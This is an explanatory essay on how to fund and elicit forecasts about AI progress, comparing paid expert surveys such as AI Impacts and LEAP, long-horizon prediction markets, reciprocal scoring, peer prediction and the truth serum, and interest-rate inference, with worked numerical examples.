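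Finally, somebody has to check the work, and few readers will look through 212 sources to see whether they support an answer of 7%. Coefficient Giving suggested testing an AI system's explanation by asking the system which facts its answer depends on, changing one of them, and seeing whether the answer changes. For example, if a system gives METR's 3.6-month doubling time as the main basis for its 100-hour forecast, the forecast should fall sharply when the tester changes the doubling time to seven months.

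Coefficient Giving originally planned to spend $8 million to $10 million on this and related work. When it decided to close its Forecasting Fund in February 2026, it said it expected to support fewer projects than it had announced.

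## Paying experts to answer surveys and sit on panels

Anyone who wants to know what economists or AI researchers expect can pay them to answer a survey. A market price can't show what a particular group expects, because it doesn't reveal who traded. A survey also lets people give their reasons. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that produced 1.7 million words of explanation in its first three surveys, although members of the public wrote more than half of those words.

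People will also answer questions that nobody would trade. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on a survey that asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. A trader who bet on such a catastrophe might die in it, and one who bet against it happening by 2100 would wait more than seventy years to be paid. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. Conditional forecasts like these are awkward for a market, which would have to cancel the trades on the scenario that didn't happen.

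Most surveys have no penalty for being wrong. An expert paid a flat fee earns the same for a careless forecast as for a careful one, and nobody else can make money by correcting the careless one.

### Four ways to ask

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the latest published round, from October 2023. AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15% according to its *FAQ*. It paid participants $50 for about 15 minutes, with no bonus for accuracy, and the payments used much of the money it had raised for the survey. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but in October 2025 still described the results as "coming soon", so the newest published answers are three years old.

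A short survey like this collects quick guesses, and small changes in wording can shift them a lot. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answer was 17 years. It asked the other half how likely such machines were by certain fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. That difference is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

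The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, had far fewer participants and required much more work from each. Its organisers, now at the Forecasting Research Institute, approached research groups and university departments, advertised online, and chose the best-qualified applicants. With no fixed list of invitees, the tournament has no meaningful response rate. Over several months, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to change one another's minds. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was one of the funders. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap.

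The institute's monthly panel, LEAP, began in June 2025. Murphy and colleagues listed 4,013 experts, mainly from citation rankings, the teams behind leading AI models and the staff of policy organisations. Of these, 280 joined, or about 7%. Others joined in different ways, such as through recommendations from people already invited. By the time the first results appeared, 339 experts had completed at least one survey.

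LEAP pays experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year of twelve surveys. It also offers prizes for accuracy, measured by the Brier score for probabilities and by other proper scoring rules for quantities. Separate prizes go to the best explanations. People and AI systems judge these together, using criteria that the institute keeps secret so that panelists can't tailor their explanations to them. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years for the panel, and the donor Craig Falls also supported it.

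For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked each participant for about eight hours. They contacted 4,866 experts found through publications, conferences and employers, and 147 finished the survey. They kept the 121 who met their criteria: 69 economists and 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy. The study also included 38 superforecasters. Experts earned $100 an hour for five to ten hours, and superforecasters earned $60 an hour. The researchers promised $500 each to the ten experts who gave the best explanations but paid no bonus for accuracy. Open Philanthropy funded this study too.

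### The newest forecasts

On most questions, experts' and superforecasters' forecasts are closer to each other than to the public's. In spring 2026, LEAP asked when an AI model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, as measured by METR. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. All three groups expected the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be between three and four hours. METR published an 80% time horizon estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

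In the next LEAP survey, in May and June, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%.

In the economic study, most respondents expected AI to become much more capable without changing the economy much. The median economist and the median superforecaster both expected American output to be growing by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, while AI experts expected 3.0%. The groups differed more when they had to assume that AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists then expected 3.5% growth in the late 2040s, superforecasters 4.0% and AI experts 5.3%. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance.

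People in the same group disagreed widely, which these medians don't show. Karger and colleagues examined whether forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become or about its effect on the economy. Disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for 0.3% of the total variation in growth forecasts for 2030, while disagreement about growth within the same scenario accounted for 16.1%. A market price for future growth could not have separated these two disagreements.

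One superforecaster who took part doubts that the two can be separated so neatly, arguing in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) that the usual assumptions about how slowly technology spreads will fail if AI can create and run new companies. Two people who both accept the rapid scenario for 2030 may also imagine very different AI systems in 2045. The objection seems right for the forecasts for the 2040s but weaker for 2030, the year the 0.3% and 16.1% refer to.

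### Whether experts need something to lose

One objection to the economic study is that it gave the economists no financial reason to forecast accurately. They could earn up to $1,000 for their time and perhaps $500 for a good explanation, but none of this money depended on how fast the economy grew. The study also reports forecasts by group, so an economist who is badly wrong won't be embarrassed either.

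An anonymous economist on a flat fee has nothing to lose, but also has no financial reason to exaggerate, because they aren't advertising a fund or trying to win a contest. The main danger is carelessness, such as copying the recent trend. The economists forecast 2.5% growth for 2030, close to the 2.4% average of the previous five years. A lazy forecaster would have written the same thing, but a careful one might have too, after concluding that businesses will adopt AI slowly and that an ageing population will hold back growth. Many of the economists gave reasons of this kind, and their forecast was higher than most official ones, so they had not simply looked up the government's figure.

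Experiments suggest that paying for accuracy sometimes helps. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ezra Karger and others in which people forecast more accurately when a proper scoring rule determined their pay. A 1999 review by Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth covered 74 experiments with different levels of pay. Higher pay most often had no effect on average performance, but it tended to help with judgments that people could improve by trying harder.

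Payment can also discourage people from using a survey to express loyalty. John Bullock and colleagues found in 2015 that Democrats and Republicans disagreed much less about political facts when they earned a small amount for each correct answer. AI researchers and economists may be loyal to their employers or to positions they have taken in public, and a bonus for accuracy could make them less likely to give forecasts that mainly signal those loyalties.

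None of this shows how much a bonus would have changed the economists' forecasts. A bonus would probably matter most for questions where a few hours of reading can improve the answer, such as METR's next estimate. Reading will tell an economist little about growth in 2050, and a bonus paid in 2050 is a weak incentive anyway. Karger and colleagues could have tested the objection by adding some questions that settle within a year and offering an accuracy bonus to a random half of the economists.

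The Social Science Prediction Platform, a site where researchers forecast the results of studies before they are known, combines a flat fee with a bonus. According to the Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel*, members earn $200 for each six months in which they complete at least 80% of the surveys. After a year, the more accurate half earn another $300. If the site posts 20 surveys every six months, members have to complete 32 in a year:

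- Flat fee: $400 ÷ 32 = $12.50 per survey
- Average bonus: 50% × $300 = $150 a year, or about $4.70 per survey
- Reward for working harder: if extra effort raises the chance of a bonus from 50% to 70%, it earns 20% × $300 = $60 a year, or about $1.90 per survey

The fee gets people to take part, but the bonus pays for only a few minutes of extra thought on each survey. Giving the bonus to half the members encourages less gambling than a single large prize would. But it also encourages members to stay close to what they expect everyone else to forecast, because an average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts in it. If all the members do this, the panel's median will be reasonably accurate, but the panel will produce few new ideas.

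Higher pay doesn't necessarily bring more effort. The median LEAP expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, earning about $227 an hour. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes for half the fee, or about $56 an hour. About 47% of the superforecasters' explanations were longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'. Many superforecasters presumably enjoy the work. A sponsor may therefore get more effort by choosing people who care about forecasting than by offering a small bonus to people who don't.

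A flat fee also can't give more influence to someone who has strong reasons to disagree. The superforecaster who criticised the economic study put the chance of rapid AI progress at 49% and expected the economy to grow by 32% a year between 2030 and 2050. In a market, such a person could bet heavily and move the price. In the survey, they were one superforecaster out of 38 and barely affected the median. This protects the result from cranks, but it may also leave out the view of a lone forecaster who is right.

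### Who doesn't answer

Most of the experts whom these projects approach never take part, while most superforecasters do:

| Group | Approached | Took part | Share | Approximate pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% | $200 |
| LEAP experts on the original list | 4,013 | 280 | 7% | $227 |
| LEAP superforecasters | 67 | 60 | 90% | $56 |
| Experts, economic study | 4,866 | 147 | 3% | $100 |
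| Superforecasters, economic study | 54 | 38 | 70% | $60 |

The economic study required the most time in one go and paid the least per hour, so its low acceptance rate isn't surprising. Its list of staff at AI companies had 2,209 names before the researchers removed duplicates, and only 30 of these people finished the survey. The critical superforecaster suspects that the staff who expected the least from AI were the most willing to take a day off work for the survey.

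A small difference in willingness to reply can shift a survey's result considerably. Suppose half of 2,200 AI company employees give rapid progress a 50% chance and the other half give it 10%, so the true average is 30%. If 1% of the first half and 2% of the second half reply, the survey gets 11 answers of 50% and 22 answers of 10%. The average is then about 23%, and no one could detect the error from the answers alone.

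The usual remedy is to compare respondents with everyone invited and give more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. Staff of leading AI companies made up 18% of the experts LEAP invited but only 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety, made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both imbalances and found that the main results hardly changed.

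That is reassuring, but reweighting assumes that the AI company employees who replied think like those who didn't. If the busiest or best-informed employees didn't reply, giving the others more weight won't recover their views. In the economic study, Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists by experience and continent, because those who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. They had too few AI experts to reweight them too. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of famous economists the researchers had specifically tried to recruit.

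AI Impacts has better evidence against one suspicion, that people worried about AI are more likely to answer a survey about it. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced AI gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else. Worried researchers may still have been more likely to reply, but that doesn't explain the 5% median.

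AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to take part. They also expected human-level machines sooner, so their underrepresentation probably makes the survey's dates a little too late.

A panel can also lose people after it starts. The number of experts completing LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first month and the second, then by 4% the month after. If sceptics leave, the median will rise even though nobody has changed their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute checked for this by comparing the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both the first survey and the eighth. Both groups had raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040, so the rise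 wasn't due only to changes in membership.

A reader can check most of this in a few minutes. A report should state how many people the researchers invited and how many replied, and compare the two groups on something related to their opinions, such as where they work. Results are suspect if the invitation gave away the topic, if a trend over time includes different people each year, or if a claim about "leading experts" depends on a handful of them. Even a survey with 2,778 replies will give a precise but wrong estimate if the 85% of people who didn't reply would, on average, have answered differently.

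### What an expert forecast costs

LEAP's published figures allow a rough estimate. Assume that the Open Philanthropy grant pays for two years of monthly surveys with 5.5 questions each, and that 277 experts answer every time, the number given in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025):

- Questions: 24 surveys × 5.5 = 132
- Expert answers: 132 × 277 ≈ 36,600
- Grant per expert answer: $1,071,000 ÷ 36,600 ≈ $29

The true cost must be higher, because the experts' fees alone would come to $1,108,000, more than the grant. Fees for 58 superforecasters and about 1,000 members of the public, who get $8 per survey, bring the total to roughly $1.42 million. That is $39 per expert answer, excluding any prizes and the question writers' salaries. But an answer often contains several forecasts. One question about a mathematics test required three estimates for each of three dates, so each estimate cost only a few dollars.

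The cost per question is more useful to a planner who wants one good median forecast. On the same assumptions, LEAP spends at least $10,800 in fees on each question. That would pay for two of the $5,000 research projects in the earlier examples, and an AI system can produce a forecast for $8. But neither the research projects nor the AI forecast would show how widely experts disagree or let a government say that it had consulted them.

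A smaller panel would give nearly the same median for much less money. In LEAP's third survey, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030. A quarter of the experts said 9% or less, and a quarter said 30% or more. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, the median of 277 experts has a typical sampling error of about 1.2 percentage points. A panel of 69 would raise that error to about 2.3 points and cut the experts' fees by three quarters, saving about $415,000 a year. A sponsor could use some of the savings to recruit the AI company staff who ignored the first invitation, by offering higher fees and contacting them personally.

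## Paying for answers that come late or never

If a government opens a market on how many bookkeepers will have jobs in 2031, traders will have to wait five years for their money. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if bookkeeping employment halves by then costs 50 cents, and a trader believes the chance is 60%. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, uses the same figures to show why she won't buy it:

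- Expected payout from the contract: 60% × $1 = $0.60
- The same $0.50 in a safe bond at 4% a year: $0.50 × 1.04⁵ ≈ $0.61

Her ten-point advantage over the market is worth nothing, even before she counts the risk and the cost of her research. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% has no reason to bet against the event either. The price can therefore stay at 50 cents as long as everyone's estimate is between about 39% and 61%. For a contract that settles in ten years, the range widens to 26% to 74%.

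Waiting also distorts the prices of very unlikely events. Even to a trader who is certain that an event won't happen, a "no" contract that pays $1 in five years is worth only 82 cents today. If a few enthusiasts push the price of a "yes" up to 15 cents, nobody gains by pushing it back down, because a "no" then costs 85 cents. Werner Antweiler showed in 2012 that this effect pulls prices towards 50 cents. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found the same pattern in 1,787 markets on the now-closed betting site Intrade. In markets with more than 100 days left, prices near 20 or 80 cents were off by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points.

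A trader can avoid the wait by selling early. If other traders raise the price from 50 to 60 cents within a year, she makes 20%. But then she is betting on what other traders will think next year, which may have little to do with bookkeepers.

### What interest on stakes fixes

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025. By early 2026, Kalshi was paying 3.25% and Polymarket 4%. At 4%, the trader in the example would earn about 11 cents of interest over five years if the price stayed at 50 cents. Her expected total would be 71 cents, which restores her ten-cent advantage over the bond.

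It doesn't give her an advantage over other investments. American shares have returned about 10% a year on average over the past century, and at that rate her 50 cents would grow to 81 cents. The platforms also pay interest on a contract's current value, so her interest halves if the price falls to 25 cents. And she still has a 40% chance of losing her stake.

Few long contracts have settled since the platforms introduced interest, so Maresca tested the effect of interest in 400 simulated markets. In each, ten AI traders started with $10,000 and could buy contracts or keep their money for a safe or a risky investment. The true probability of the event was either 5% or 95%, and each trader saw a different sample of evidence about it.

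| | Settles in 4 days, no interest | Settles in 2 years, no interest | Settles in 2 years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of traders' wealth in the market | 75% | 17% | 62% |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

Interest removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy, but the loss was small. Antweiler's theory, adapted to this experiment, predicts an error of about six points. Maresca suggests that errors earlier studies attributed to the wait may have arisen because distant events are harder to forecast. The effect on participation was much larger, which matters because a market with more money in it is harder to manipulate.

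However, the simulated traders received their evidence for free. The experiment shows that paying interest can lead informed people to trade, but not that it would cover the cost of becoming informed. A trader who spends $5,000 on research today needs to make $6,083 from it in five years to match the bond.

### Why nobody can collect on extinction

A contract that pays $1 if humanity is extinct by 2100 is worthless because nobody would be left to collect. The opposite contract pays $1 in 74 years if humanity survives, so it is worth about 5 cents today at 4% interest, even to someone certain of survival. A prediction market needs the buyers of the two contracts to put up $1 between them, so they would never trade. Paying interest on that money would raise the value of the survival contract to almost $1, but the extinction contract's price would then be close to zero whatever the real risk.

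Scoring rules fail for the same reason. Suppose a sponsor promises to pay $100 × (1 − Brier score) in 2100 for a forecast of the risk of human extinction by then. A forecaster who thinks the risk is 10% gets paid only if humanity survives, and in that case she gets $99 for saying 10% and $100 for saying 0%. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives a more ordinary example. If a manager asks an employee whether the firm will go bankrupt this quarter and promises a later reward for a correct answer, the employee should always say no, because a bankrupt firm won't pay.

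The distortion is smaller for catastrophes that people might survive. If a forecaster thinks the risk is 10% and expects money to be half as useful to her after a catastrophe, she does best under the Brier rule by reporting about 5%. A flat fee, which most surveys pay, at least gives forecasters no reason to understate the risk.

One way around this is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to return $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. For Yudkowsky the bet is a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which he won't have to repay if he is right. But it reveals little about how likely he thought that outcome was, because the end of the world would also free him from repaying an ordinary bank loan.

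### Paying for a nearer event instead

A sponsor can look for a question that will settle soon and whose answer tends to correlate with the answer to the distant one. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI systems start completing software projects that last several weeks, or if they automate more than half of AI research. The 100-hour question could be a similar early indicator for bookkeeping jobs in 2035.

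How much this helps depends on how closely the two events are connected. Suppose bookkeeping jobs have a 60% chance of halving by 2035 if a model reaches 100 hours by June 2027, and a 40% chance if none does. If the 100-hour forecast is 50%, the jobs forecast is also 50%. Research that raises the 100-hour forecast to 70% raises the jobs forecast to only 54%. The sponsor has paid for a better estimate of METR's next result, but nobody has an incentive to check the 60% and the 40%, which matter more. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call good proxies for long-run outcomes elusive.

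Choice-matching, which Jakša Cvitanić and colleagues proposed in 2019, is meant to pay for both answers. Forecasters say whether bookkeeping jobs will halve by 2035 and give a probability for the 100-hour question. Part of each forecaster's pay depends on her own score on the 100-hour question, and the rest depends on the average score of everyone who gave the same answer about bookkeeping jobs. A forecaster who doubts that AI will improve quickly will expect other doubters to score better and want to be grouped with them, so she should answer honestly that the jobs won't halve.

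This fails for someone who, like many economists, expects AI to improve quickly but businesses to adopt it slowly. She thinks a model will pass 100 hours and bookkeepers will keep their jobs. If most people who expect bookkeepers to keep their jobs also doubt that a model will pass 100 hours, she will earn more by pretending to expect mass unemployment.

Ewa Zawojska and Michał Krawczyk had a similar difficulty in a Warsaw study of how much residents would pay for new solar panels. They used donations to reforestation as the stand-in, but only 54% of participants thought that people who would pay more for the panels would also give more to reforestation, and 25% thought they would give less.

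### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose paying forecasters without waiting for any outcome. The sponsor divides people with good track records into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster's pay depends on how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to be careful and unbiased, her best guess at its median is her own best guess at the truth.

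But she might not expect that. In an example from the study, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize if they all give the same number. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Any of the three numbers wins if everyone chooses it. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, they have to do it too to win.

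The first experiment used ten questions that would settle within weeks, so that the researchers could check the forecasts. The subjects included COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and offered five $100 prizes in each. One group competed on accuracy against the real outcomes, another on closeness to a panel of 17 superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and the third entered a lottery. On a scale where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal scoring group and −0.34 for the lottery group. When the researchers also graded how well people had judged their own uncertainty, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly but significantly worse than the accuracy group.

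This is encouraging, but Lehmann notes that the participants were predicting superforecasters, not a second team like themselves. The superforecasters were also competing for accuracy prizes, which kept their forecasts tied to reality. Neither team would have that incentive on a question about 2100.

In the second experiment, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how thirteen policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The two teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Nobody can check most of those estimates, because the government never adopted the policies in that form. The forecasters also predicted total deaths without any new policy, and these predictions were much too low. Their median for 2020 was 280,000, but the actual figure was about 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but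 the country had recorded almost 317,000 by the end of September.

Two independent teams can therefore agree closely and share a large error. Seven of the 19 participants who answered a follow-up survey also said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, although they put the average difference at only 15%.

### Peer prediction and the truth serum

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, pays people according to how well their answers predict other people's answers. Suppose a sponsor asks experts whether AI will do most bookkeeping by 2040. The sponsor knows that about 40% of experts believe it will. An expert who believes it expects 55% of the others to say yes, and an expert who doesn't believe it expects 30% to. The sponsor treats each "yes" as a 55% forecast that another randomly chosen expert will say yes,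 and each "no" as a 30% forecast, and pays each expert $100 × (1 − the forecast's Brier score).

- An expert who believes "yes" and says so earns about $75 on average.
- If she says "no" while everyone else is honest, she earns about $69.
- If all the experts say "no" regardless of what they believe, they each earn $91.

Under peer prediction, honesty pays best for each person if everyone else is honest, but everyone can earn more by giving the same answer. Xi Alice Gao and colleagues tested a simple version with online workers in 2014, and the players soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better. Workers paid a fixed fee answered more truthfully. The comparison favoured the fixed fee, because the players could practise over many rounds and telling the truth required no research.

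The sponsor also has to know the 40%, 55% and 30% in advance. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes this requirement by asking each expert an extra question: what share of the others will say yes? The rule then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 40% of experts say yes and everyone had predicted 25%, then

- score for "yes" = ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 0.47
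- score for "no" = ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75) ≈ −0.22

Experts also earn points for predicting the shares accurately. The rule encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. An expert who believes "yes" expects more people to say yes than an expert who believes "no" would. She therefore expects the average prediction for "yes" to be too low, which would make her own answer surprisingly common.

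This argument assumes that all the experts started from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned. It also takes a lot of explaining, so Prelec suggested simply telling people that they will earn the most by being truthful, and most experiments have done that. In one, people who only had to say how much of their earnings they would donate said 77%. Those who had also heard the message about truthfulness said 47%, close to the 44% donated by people who could really give their earnings away.

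Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and points out that these experiments mostly test the message, which would work equally well with any formula or none. The message may also be false, since honesty is the best strategy only if other people are honest too. When researchers used the truth serum for long-term forecasts of energy prices, the scores made little sense. Experts received high scores for predicting that Australian oil prices would rise by 11% to 25% or by at least 51%, but negative scores for predicting a rise between those ranges.

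### Markets that settle themselves

A market can also use its own final forecast in place of the outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which traders arrive one at a time and see all earlier forecasts. After each trade, the market closes with a small fixed probability. When it closes, contracts pay out at the final forecast, so a "yes" contract pays 65 cents if the last forecast is 65%. The last few traders receive a flat fee.

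The payments otherwise follow Hanson's market scoring rule. With b at $10,000, a trader who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% makes $823 if the final forecast is also 70%. She makes $399 if it is 65% and loses $872 if it returns to 50%.

A trader could try to mislead the people who trade after her. Suppose her evidence supports 49%, but the others know she might have found evidence supporting 99%. If she claims 99% and the next trader knows very little, he will believe her, and she will score much better than if she had told the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this by making sure several more traders arrive before the market settles on a price. If those traders bring enough independent evidence, her false report hardly affects the final forecast, and she earns the most by reporting honestly.

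That independence is doubtful for AI forecasts because most traders probably rely on the same few public sources. The proof also leaves out the cost of research. If every trader repeats the existing price, they all earn nothing, so they would earn more by sharing what they know. But a trader who has to spend $5,000 to learn something may still prefer to repeat the price and earn nothing.

Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments on their design, and existing experiments on similar markets provide only weak evidence. In 2020 Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij asked people to trade on the share of black balls in an urn, and found that self-resolving markets were as accurate as ordinary ones. However, many participants failed a test on the rules, so they may have thought they were in an ordinary market. An earlier study with 78 people found that three kinds of self-resolving market did slightly worse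 than an ordinary one. On yes-or-no questions, none of the three did better than guessing.

### The trouble with rewarding agreement

All of these schemes pay a forecaster according to what other people say, so they can penalize her for knowing more. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) illustrates this with the question of which American state is closest to Africa. The answer is Maine, but most people guess Florida. An expert who is paid for matching others and expects them to say Florida has an incentive to say Florida too.

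An employee who has seen an unreleased model reach 150 hours would be in the same position under reciprocal scoring. If the other team can't know about the model, its median will be close to 50%, and so will her best report. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams make such secrets rare. If each of the 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. This reply is reasonable for an obscure article in a foreign language, but not for a company's confidential test results. Whoever finds the fact also has to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

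People who share no secrets can still agree on something easier to judge than the truth. In an example from Kong and Schoenebeck, students grade essays by judging either the writing style, which each student gets right 90% of the time, or the quality of the argument, which each gets right 70% of the time. Two students who judge style agree 82% of the time, compared with 58% for two who judge the argument. Paying for agreement therefore encourages them to ignore the argument. Similarly, AI forecasters could agree almost perfectly by all extending METR's trend line.

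Kong and Schoenebeck propose asking experts for both their own answer and the answer they expect from people who know less. Someone who says "Maine, but most people will say Florida" shows knowledge that a guesser lacks, and the sponsor can pay more for it. The method works only if experts can predict what less informed people think and at least two of the experts know the answer.

Paying people for agreeing with each other can motivate some research when the truth is the easiest thing to agree on. In an experiment by Aurélien Baillon and colleagues, people guessed which of two boxes of coloured marbles the researchers had chosen, and could do extra unpaid work to draw a marble from the chosen box as evidence. Those who bet on the real answer did the most extra work, followed by those who bet on other people's answers, and then those paid a fixed fee.

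### How a panel question went wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute faced this problem when it asked LEAP, its monthly expert panel, how fast AI would progress by the end of 2030. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, but people in 2030 might disagree about which one had happened. So it could score the forecasts, the institute asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each scenario in 2030.

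The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The first version of the report on the panel stated that "the average expert thinks there is a 23% chance" that the world would most closely match that scenario. A footnote instead described the figure as the panelists' estimate of the probability that LEAP would choose that scenario. Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake, and the blogger titotal explained it in detail on the forum.

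The difference can be large. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The share she should predict is

(0.23 × 90%) + (0.77 × 20%) ≈ 36%

Under the same assumptions, an expert who answers 23% gives rapid progress only about a 4% chance. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute used squared error, which rewards predicting the average share. If it had used absolute error, this expert should have answered 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

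Probably few panelists did this arithmetic. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. Some answers are probably ordinary probabilities and others predicted shares, and no one can now tell which are which.

The institute corrected the three passages that reported the result. The main one now states that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to say that AI progress most closely matches the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, defended asking experts to predict the panel's answers, arguing that this produces a forecast the institute can reward and stops a stubborn expert from repeating a personal view. He also argued that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's five main findings. titotal accepted that the mistake concerned one of the 18 questions, but considered that question the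 one readers cared about most.

titotal recommends asking experts directly for the probability of rapid progress, and then asking separately what the panel will say. The institute could score only the second answer, but readers would know what the first one meant. This wouldn't fix another problem that Bouchard raised. Even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load some dishwashers, so an expert who expected less than that had no suitable option.

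### Reading forecasts from interest rates

Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky was a loan, and millions of people already make and take out loans. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that if people expected AI to transform the economy or end the world, interest rates would show it. People who expect to be far richer in 2040 have less reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have none. Both groups would save less or borrow more, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract money. In the standard economic model,

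real interest rate ≈ impatience + (a × expected growth) + yearly risk of extinction

The real rate is the interest rate after inflation, and *a* measures how strongly people prefer to spend evenly over time. With impatience at 1%, *a* equal to 1 and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. If people expect 10% growth, it rises to 11%. If they instead expect 2% growth and a 2% risk of extinction each year, it rises to 5%.

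When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument, the US government could borrow for 30 years at a real rate below 2%. They concluded that investors did not expect either kind of transformation within that time. They also compared countries and found that higher expected growth went together with higher long-term real rates.

Bond traders can profit from a forecast about 2040 long before then. If the rate on a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end rises from 2% to 3%, its price falls by about 25%, and anyone who bet against the bond makes money immediately. Even someone who expects extinction can profit, as long as other investors become worried early enough for the money to be useful.

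A few people who correctly expect rapid AI progress can't move a bond market worth tens of trillions of dollars, and they may go bankrupt before others agree with them. Interest rates depend on inflation, government borrowing and central banks as well as expectations about AI. A high rate also wouldn't show whether investors expected riches or extinction, and a planner would want to prepare very differently for each.

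Expecting powerful AI could instead lower interest rates if enough people respond by saving more. A bookkeeper who expects to lose her job to AI has a good reason to do so, as does someone who wants to own shares before wages fall.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields, the interest rates implied by bond prices, around the major AI model releases of 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. Under the standard economic model, this implies that investors either lowered their expectations of growth or decided that extreme outcomes, such as extinction or extraordinary abundance, were less likely.

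There were only a few major releases in the two years, and other economic news also moved bonds in those weeks. Investors may also have expected even better models, in which case an impressive release could still have disappointed them. And if people respond to AI by saving more, the fall in yields could mean that the releases raised investors' expectations of AI.

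## Combining forecasts and deciding what to show

A planner who commissions a panel or a tournament gets dozens of forecasts but usually wants one number. If three people start at 50% on the 100-hour question, do some research, and report 60%, 70% and 80%, the best way to combine their reports depends on where they got their evidence.

If each of them found something different, the evidence adds up. The calculation uses odds, which are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no:

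- Individual odds: 60% is 1.5 to 1, 70% is about 2.33 to 1, and 80% is 4 to 1.
- Combined odds: 1.5 × 2.33 × 4 ≈ 14 to 1
- Combined probability: 14 ÷ 15 ≈ 93%

The combined probability is higher than any of the three forecasts because each person lacks the evidence that the other two found. But if all three read the same METR report and only interpreted it differently, they share one piece of evidence, and the best estimate stays near 70%.

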